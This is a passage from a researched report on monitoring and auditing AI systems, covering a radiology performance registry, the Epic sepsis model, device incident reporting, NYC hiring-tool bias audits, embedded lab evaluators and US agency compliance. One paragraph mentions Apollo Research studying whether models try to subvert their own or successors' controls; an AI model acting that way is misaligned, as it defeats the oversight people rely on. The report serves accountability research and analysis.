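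According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, participating sites submit the AI's results, the radiologist's report, patient demographics, and scan details such as equipment and protocol. The images stay at the hospital, and local software removes identifying details other than the scan date from the submitted data. A large language model then reads each report and answers a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull. The registry compares that answer with the imaging AI's result and calculates how often the two agree. Each site can see its own trend, the national figure and the figure for similar facilities.

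The registry covers twelve uses, including blood clots in the lung, collapsed lungs and broken necks (ACR, 2026). When a site's figures look odd, staff can open the disputed cases locally and compare the image, the report and the AI's output. *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026) gives the example of a scanner software upgrade that lowers agreement for one model. Filtering the results by scanner and software version would point to the cause, and the hospital could then raise it with its IT staff and the vendor.

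That example is hypothetical, as are the others in their article. ACR's announcements describe how the registry works but don't give the number of failures it has caught, tools it has led hospitals to withdraw or patients it has protected. Participation seems to have started small. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported four health systems fully live and dozens more in contracting or onboarding. ACR told the FDA in December 2025 that 2,321 facilities were using the software that sites use to submit their data, but that software also serves other programmes. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a large hospital, since fees run from $1,500 to $12,500 depending on the number of locations and radiologists. Connecting the systems is probably a bigger one, and ACR lists integration among the barriers.

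A more basic weakness of the registry's measure is that it treats the radiologist's report as the right answer, although the radiologist may have seen the AI's result before writing it. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans, and radiologists correct 20 of those errors, accept the other 30, and leave the correct results alone. The AI and the reports then agree on 980 scans, so agreement is 98% although the AI's accuracy is 95%. If the radiologists become more trusting and correct only five errors, agreement rises to 99.5% while the number of wrong reports rises from 30 to 45. The registry can therefore detect a scanner problem that radiologists notice case by case without seeing the pattern, but not the automation bias that Dratsch's mammogram study found even in very experienced readers.

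The language model adds errors of its own. ACR calls the model's answers "surrogate ground truth" and acknowledges that such models can hallucinate. A change in the agreement rate could also come from an update to the language model, so that model needs monitoring too. These difficulties will grow as AI begins to draft the reports, since a draft that a radiologist has lightly edited is a poor check on the AI that wrote it. In mid-2026 ACR said it was working on an automated way to assess report-drafting models in the registry.

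Hospitals could improve the measure by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's result. This would be expensive, and the same sample-size arithmetic would apply, but it would give the registry some right answers that the AI had not influenced.

ACR is also making monitoring a condition of accreditation. Its existing recognition scheme relies on organisations attesting that they follow good practice. *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that a new accreditation programme, announced on 1 December, will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess continuous performance monitoring, among other things.

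### The Epic sepsis model

Monitoring for drift would not have caught the best-known failure of a hospital prediction tool, because the tool seems to have performed poorly from the start. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In June 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019.

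Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet. The researchers excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened, since a prediction adds little when the doctor already knows about the sepsis.

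Elsewhere, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Later research found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Wong and colleagues suggest that one cause was the model's use of antibiotic orders as a predictor, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

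A hospital that only compared each month's inputs with the previous month's could have run the model for years without a warning. It needed to compare the model's scores with its own patients' outcomes. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without making this comparison.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, with the old version running silently on the same patients. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

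The sepsis model still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of the sepsis cases in the study, only 13% to 26% of the encounters it flagged were sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get very different results. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital validate the model locally and suppress repeat alerts. Their study measured prediction, so it doesn't show whether better prediction led to fewer deaths.

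The correction has also spread slowly. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations were still using the original. This was four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the new version came out. Outsiders had found and diagnosed the problem, and Epic had released a correction, but nobody could require every hospital to adopt it.

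### Incidents that nobody reports

Incident reports are meant to catch harm that routine measurement misses. The AI Act's reporting duties for deployers do not apply yet, and the state laws that bind developers of the most advanced models are new. Medical devices have had a reporting system for much longer, so experience with them gives some indication of how well reporting might work for AI.

The FDA's public database of device problems, MAUDE, takes mandatory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from patients and clinicians. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* warns that nobody can use it to work out how common any type of event is, because events may be under-reported. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a systematic review, raises the concern that many adverse events involving AI devices remain hidden, and adds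 that details of reported events are often not public.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined MAUDE reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2010 through 2023. Much of the data was missing, and what remained was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing on some of the most important risks, such as whether the patients in a model's training data resembled those it was used on. The coding scheme that *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used to sort MAUDE reports is also coarse. One of its 27 top-level categories covers software problems, and it groups AI systems with ordinary programs.

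Better forms would help only partly. Before anyone files a report on the sepsis tool, a staff member must notice that a patient came to harm, suspect the software, know where to report it and find the time. If each of these happened half the time, one incident in 16 would reach the database. Staff are especially unlikely to suspect the software when it misses a case, because a doctor treating sepsis that was caught late has no wrong alert to point to. Unequal error rates between groups may never be reported as an incident, because no single case reveals them.

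A low count can therefore mean that the tool is safe or that the hospital isn't looking closely, so anyone comparing counts would first have to correct for how hard each hospital looks. Manufacturers also have a stronger duty to report than hospitals do, even though hospitals have the patients and their records. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* lists surveillance requirements for manufacturers under FDA and EU rules, but mainly standards and frameworks for hospitals.

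*A general framework* recommends repairing MAUDE and developing transparent surveillance that does not depend on reports of individual events. ACR has asked the FDA to count participation in registries such as its own towards manufacturers' monitoring commitments. ACR charges for that registry, so it has a financial interest in the FDA's decision, but the proposal would at least link manufacturers' monitoring duties to hospitals' data. It would do less for transparency unless the results became public, since the registry's performance reports currently go to participating sites.

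## What makes an AI system auditable, and do audits find what is wrong?

Outsiders usually have to take an organisation's word for how well its AI works. An audit should give them better evidence, because someone who is not responsible for the system examines it against stated criteria. But an auditor can only examine what the organisation recorded, so auditability starts with records of individual decisions.

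### Reconstructing a rejected loan

In an invented example, a bank's AI model scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and a loan officer accepts or overrides its recommendation. On 3 March the bank turns down a woman who earns €2,400 a month. She complains in October, and an auditor tries to find out what happened. The auditor needs seven records:

| Record | What it shows here | The problem if it is missing |
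|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2 scored the application | The bank now runs version 4.3, which may score her differently |
| Input | The model received an income of €240 | Her paper form has the right income, so the mistake is invisible |
| Output | A score of 38, with a cut-off of 50 | Nobody can tell whether a rerun matches the original |
| Human action | The officer accepted the recommendation | The officer may have overruled a favourable score |
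| Reason | "Score below cut-off" | The officer may have had other grounds, such as an unpaid debt |
| Time | The officer had the file open for 40 seconds | Nobody can tell whether the officer had time to read the payslip |
| Proof that nobody altered the record | The record matches a digital fingerprint from 3 March | Someone may have tidied it up after the complaint |

With all seven, the auditor can load version 4.2, enter an income of €240 and get the original score of 38. With the correct income, the score is 61. The model worked as its developers intended, but the income lost a digit before it reached the model, and the officer didn't notice despite having the payslip. The bank can now reconsider her application and look for others with implausibly low incomes.

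If the bank had kept only her form and the rejection letter, the auditor could do little more than run the current model on the form, which gives her 63. That score would suggest that the rejection was a mistake, but it would not show whether the old model, the data or the officer caused it. The bank would not know what to fix or whom else it had wrongly turned down.

A version number is useful only if the bank also kept that version of the model. Language models are even harder to audit this way because they can give different answers to the same input, so the auditor may have to rely on the stored output. The records also have to last long enough. The AI Act's six-month minimum would have run out before this applicant complained. Financial rules may require a bank to keep its logs longer, but an employer that followed only the Act's minimum could already have deleted its logs.

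### What a hash can prove

The fingerprint in the table's last row is a content hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, "hello" gives a string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. If someone at the bank later changes €240 to €2,400 in the loan record, the new hash will not match the one from March.

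A person who can change the record may also be able to replace the stored hash. The bank can make this harder by including each record's hash in the next record, so that changing one entry alters every hash after it. It can also send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its regulator, every night. Nobody at the bank could then rewrite an earlier entry without creating a mismatch with the outsider's copy.

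A matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since the bank hashed it. If the software writes "payslip reviewed" whenever an officer clicks "accept", even if the officer never reviewed it, the false entry still gets a valid hash. An intact log can also omit important events, such as applications that the website lost or a manager's instruction to stop overriding the model. An auditor can find some omissions by comparing the log with a source that the bank's AI team doesn't control. For example, if the post room received 1,000 applications and the log contains 970, the bank has to explain the missing 30.

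### The model, the process and the outcome

Auditors can examine three things. A model audit runs the system on test cases and measures its errors. A process audit checks whether the organisation has suitable procedures and follows them. An outcome audit looks at what happened to the people the system affected.

The bank could pass the first two kinds of audit. Version 4.2 scores applications well when it receives the right incomes, and the bank's trained officers log every review. An outcome audit might show that one branch was rejecting unusually many people with good incomes, if the digit went missing often enough to show up in the totals. The auditor would then need the records of individual decisions to find out why. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system has passed an audit unless they know which kind of audit it was.

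ISO/IEC 42001 certification is based on a process audit. A certificate shows that a certification body examined an organisation's management system, within a stated scope, and found that it met the standard. It does not show how often the organisation's products are wrong or which controls the organisation left out. The statement of applicability lists the excluded controls, but a buyer has to request it.

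Even an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be hard to check, according to Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026). The companion standard that sets out how certification bodies must demonstrate competence came out in July 2025, about 19 months after organisations could first seek certification. Earlier certificates still have some value, but the bodies that issued them had been through a more general vetting. In November 2025 the certification body BSI announced that UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. Nine months later, Tesseract Academy searched more than 9,000 records from UKAS's public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001.

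Tesseract Academy, a consultancy, advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the statement of applicability, and the certification body's name and accreditation date. It sells checks of this kind, so it benefits from finding problems, but anyone can repeat its search of the register.

A buyer who gets all of these documents still won't know whether certified organisations do less harm. Finding out would require comparing their results with those of similar uncertified organisations, or with their own results before certification, and a certification audit includes neither comparison.

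### New York's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and agencies may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The auditor must be independent. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

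The main number in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool advances 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the ratio for women is:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

US federal agencies use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, though the employer may then face a claim under discrimination law. The ratio also doesn't account for candidates' qualifications, so it can't prove on its own that a tool is biased or fair.

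When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even though few employers advance exactly half of their applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 14 men and 6 women, the same ratio for interviews is 0.43. The law does not require the employer to publish the interview ratio.

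### Missing audits that may break no law

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search for these audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with only 11 employers publishing both. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results apply more to professional jobs than to jobs in warehouses and shops.

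These figures don't establish that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and a written test 25%. It would not apply if another employer used the same tool but gave the score 35% and the interview 40%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders cannot see the weights they use.

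An employer without a visible audit may not use such a tool, may have posted the audit somewhere obscure, may have ignored the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept the result private. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where nobody outside can tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because they didn't know how many employers the law covered. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

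Employers with bad audit results have good reason not to publish them. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

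The published audits therefore probably overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. In the companion study, however, people who work in the audit industry said many, perhaps most, tools on the market break that rule.

### What the published audits leave out

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the law did make some unflattering results public. However, those results may not reflect how an employer treats its applicants.

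The rules let an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data instead. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so it did not test the hiring tool.

Missing information about applicants is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and several audits lacked this information for more applicants than they had it for. To see why it matters, suppose a tool selects 160 of 400 white applicants (40%) and 72 of 200 black applicants (36%). The impact ratio is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were black and the tool rejected them all, the true ratio would be:

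(72 / 300) / 0.40 = 0.6

If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.43. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar bounds for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this worst case is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the figure fell to 28%, which still leaves a lot of uncertainty about which ratios meet the 0.8 rule of thumb.

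The audits also lacked some of the records in the loan example. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change in a tool's results between 2023 and 2024 came from a change in the tool. Some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the old one. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires an audit every year while the employer uses the tool.

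### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential cases concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

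Two assessors should reach the same verdict on a well-specified requirement. Here the city found one problem and the other assessor found 17, which is far from agreement. The wording of the law may not be entirely to blame. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so careless checking may explain some of the difference. If all 17 problems are real and include the one the city found, the city caught about 6% of them. The real figure is unknown because the city declined to investigate them all fully.

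All 32 companies had already published bias audits, so the comparison measures how well officials checked companies that had made some attempt to comply. For the rest, the city relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. Its website invites complaints about a missing audit, summary or notice, but a job applicant can't tell whether an audit is missing without knowing how much weight the employer gives the tool. Even a well-informed complaint might not have reached the department responsible. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never did, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

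The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and stronger reviews of bias audits. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells bias audits under the law, and DLA Piper advises employers on complying with it. Both firms stand to gain from alarm about enforcement, but the figures come from the Comptroller.

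None of this shows whether Local Law 144 has made hiring fairer. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether it was reducing or increasing discrimination. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). Connecticut drew on New York's law for its own but left out the audits. From October 2027 its employers will have to give notices instead, although courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

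### Who pays the auditor, and what can the auditor see?

Under Local Law 144, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor is not allowed to have a financial stake in the company or the result, but one with a reputation for harsh reports will presumably attract fewer clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave tools a "pass" on various standards even where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool, though that could be because employers do not publish failures.

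Most employers also lease their hiring tools, so usually neither they nor their auditors can inspect the model or its training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can calculate an impact ratio, but may not be able to tell what causes a low one.

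### Evaluators inside the AI laboratories

Companies that build the most advanced AI models have recently begun giving outsiders much deeper access. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates such models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR examine the model's raw reasoning and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

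Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went further in October by giving six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

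This kind of access can reveal things that a public document leaves out. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two, but did not say how close the figure was. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

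Other experts still can't check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose which of them depended on redacted material. But it also acknowledged that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so other experts would want to see it.

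OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. A pilot with four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, followed in November. Under the terms set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The projects are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds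 Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is one of the pilot's better terms, because readers who know what the assessors could not see are less likely to mistake a narrow review for a finding that the system has no problems. The New York audits, by contrast, did not typically report the auditor's level of access.

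Financial ties and friendships can both compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though it concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and would probably have to step aside under the standards of financial auditing. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

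METR's November report is some evidence against this, because it drew attention to an awkward difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it told the public. Gyges is more convincing in arguing that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic could end METR's access after a report it disliked, which a bank cannot do to its examiners.

Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But Stanciuc reported that no standards for embedded evaluators existed in mid-September, so the auditors may start work before there are agreed criteria for the audits.

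Illinois will make yearly audits compulsory in 2028, so a developer covered by the law could not stop having them. But a developer that chooses and pays its auditor could still replace a strict one with a lenient one. A regulator could reduce that risk by appointing the auditors itself. It could also have a second auditor repeat a random sample of the audits and publish how often the two disagreed, much as New York's Comptroller did with the city's 32 companies.

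## Do institutions carry out the practices they promise or are ordered to follow?

Illinois's compulsory audits are more than a year away, but US federal agencies have already faced a deadline. Under M-25-21, they had until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The same rule and deadline applied to agencies as different as the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration (SBA), and most agencies had to publish what they had done. This makes them a good test of whether organisations do what a responsible AI rule requires.

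### Blanks in the federal inventory

OMB combines agencies' lists of AI uses into a yearly inventory. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses, 445 of which agencies labelled high-impact. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from OMB's data file in August 2026, counts the safeguards agencies reported for those 445. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also found 445 high-impact uses.

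| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Monitoring in use | 40 | 87 | – | 318 |
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |
| Consultation with users and the public | 47 | 81 | – | 317 |

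Agencies reported completing testing for 10% of high-impact uses and having an established appeal process for under 4%. But about 71% of the fields are blank, which doesn't necessarily mean the work wasn't done. If agencies had completed testing wherever the field is blank, the tested share would be 82%, so the file alone shows only that the true share is between 10% and 82%.

Many of the blanks were allowed, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to fill in these fields only for high-impact uses that were fully deployed. VA labelled 215 uses high-impact, but only 90 of them were deployed as of April. VA also seems to have left the safeguard fields out of the first version of its inventory. If OMB's file still contains that version, VA accounts for about two-thirds of the blanks.

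Brookings avoided part of this problem by looking only at deployed high-impact uses. It found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information, which is much harder to excuse. However, Brookings published its analysis on 15 April, when some agencies were still revising their entries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for instance, released its inventory in February and posted new versions in April and May, according to EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026).

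Agencies answered the testing question for 127 entries, and for 82 of those the answer was "in progress". If a tool was already in use, that answer means the agency deployed it before finishing the test it was supposed to run beforehand.

In May 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, began using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from their faces and fingerprints. Eight months later, ICE had still not finished an impact assessment or monitoring protocols, and had no adequate fail-safe or appeal process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

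By June 2026 ICE had changed its answer on monitoring to "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the entry gives no monitoring results or performance rate. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of DHS operates. An outsider can confirm that ICE answered the question but cannot check how often the app misidentifies someone.

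### What agencies did at the deadline

In April, FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had complied with AI risk management requirements. Its report, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, found that their responses varied widely.

VA had the most work to do and appears to have done much of it. It filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It took four others out of deployment, retiring them or returning them to the pre-deployment stage. The Department of Labor told FedScoop that it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short, and its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool for removing personal information.

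Other agencies also claimed more than their records showed. A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory showed that monitoring was still in development and that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

The Departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. Justice and Homeland Security had 169 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 38%. The public therefore had no update at the deadline on some of the uses with the most serious consequences for individuals, including those in policing and immigration enforcement.

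A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's operations for more than 50 days, which may partly explain why it did not comply. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that the shutdown did not justify missing a legal obligation the department had known was coming. Agencies had known about most of these practices for two years, since the Biden administration introduced similar ones in March 2024.

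DHS filled in most of the missing safeguard fields in its July update, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, asked what had been happening since April with tools that had no documented safeguards. Under M-25-21, DHS should have stopped using any that did not comply. It may have had the safeguards already and documented them late, or it may have kept using the tools while it put safeguards in place.

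### Corrections and escapes

An agency can also meet the rule by deciding that some of its tools are exempt. In a hypothetical example, six of an agency's ten deployed high-impact tools meet every requirement, so its compliance rate is 60%. The agency then relabels three of the other tools as not high-impact and calls the last one a pilot. Its compliance rate rises to 100%, although it has done no further testing and all ten tools are still running.

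If VA really stopped using its four tools, it did what the rule intended. But switching off a tool can also take away something useful. In July DHS retired a Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and its inventory does not show whether something better replaced it. It also retired ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely noncitizens were to abscond. DHS gave no reason that would show whether the deadline played a part.

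Some relabelling surely corrects earlier mistakes. The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact. One was Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant that helps write emails and summarise documents, and is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights or safety. EPA also reclassified a records management system as not high-impact, which sounds reasonable too.

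The test for which AI uses the rule covers had also become narrower. In 2024 it covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while M-25-21 covers AI that is a principal basis for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years' inventories. Of the uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, while eight other uses gained the label. A narrower definition would remove more labels than it added even if officials applied it honestly, so the imbalance doesn't prove that agencies were evading the rule.

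Some of the individual downgrades are more worrying. Nine were Justice Department law enforcement uses, and the 32 include tools that sort threats at FBI field offices. Even if an agent makes every formal decision, a threat the tool ranks low might not get attention in time. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. In *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she suggests that it would be easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials could apply that test more consistently, but it would also cover many trivial uses and leave reviewers less time for each case.

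M-25-21 presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including many in law enforcement, but lets an agency decide that a particular one is not. Agencies across the government did this for 110 uses, which are not included in the 445. In its January inventory, DHS listed 46 active uses that it had decided were not high-impact despite the presumption, nearly as many as the 51 it accepted as high-impact.

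One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants to help ICE officers find people. DHS argues that the tool only produces address data and that officers check the leads before acting. The officers' checks can't exempt the tool under M-25-21. The argument about address data is better because an address does not decide whom ICE arrests, but a wrong address could still send officers to the wrong home.

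DHS's July update included more changes of this kind. It downgraded a visa database search tool and published a reason. It also downgraded an identity app for travellers, but gave no reason and deleted the safeguard entries it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence plate reader from deployed back to pilot, also without explanation, and deleted its safeguard entries. Small, time-limited pilots can be exempt, but the reader had been in operation since September 2025.

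Outsiders usually can't tell from a new label whether an agency has corrected a mistake or avoided a duty. The deleted entries are one clue, because an agency that has honestly concluded that a tool is low-risk has no obvious reason to remove evidence that it tested the tool. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that every downgrade should at least come with a written justification. He also credited DHS with one change in the other direction, when it newly labelled an airport security screening tool high-impact.

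### Few waivers, many extensions

Agencies can set a requirement aside more openly through a written waiver, but hardly any agency has disclosed one. *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) reports that FedScoop found about 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025. All but three described a process for waivers, but none confirmed that the agency had granted any.

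After the April deadline, the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It had waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had also labelled that tool as not high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver.

Given the blanks and missed deadlines, it is more likely that agencies used few waivers because they had easier options than because they found the practices manageable. A waiver lifts only particular requirements for one system and draws attention to them, while reclassifying the system removes all of them at once.

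Delay was much more visible under the Biden administration's rule, which set a deadline of 1 December 2024. By then, agencies had identified 227 uses that could affect people's rights or safety, and 206 of these (91%) received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluation, for reducing emerging risks and for impact assessments.

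These figures are not directly comparable with those for 2026. The 227 comes from OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) as it stood that December, and the total later rose to 351 in Brookings' analysis. The extensions also covered a somewhat different set of tools. But two of the practices that agencies most often postponed in 2024, independent review and impact assessment, were also among those they least often reported as established in 2025. An extension at least provides a public record that the work is unfinished and a deadline for finishing it.

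### What inspectors found

Agencies wrote all these entries themselves. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can ask for the evidence behind them, as can the agencies' own inspectors general.

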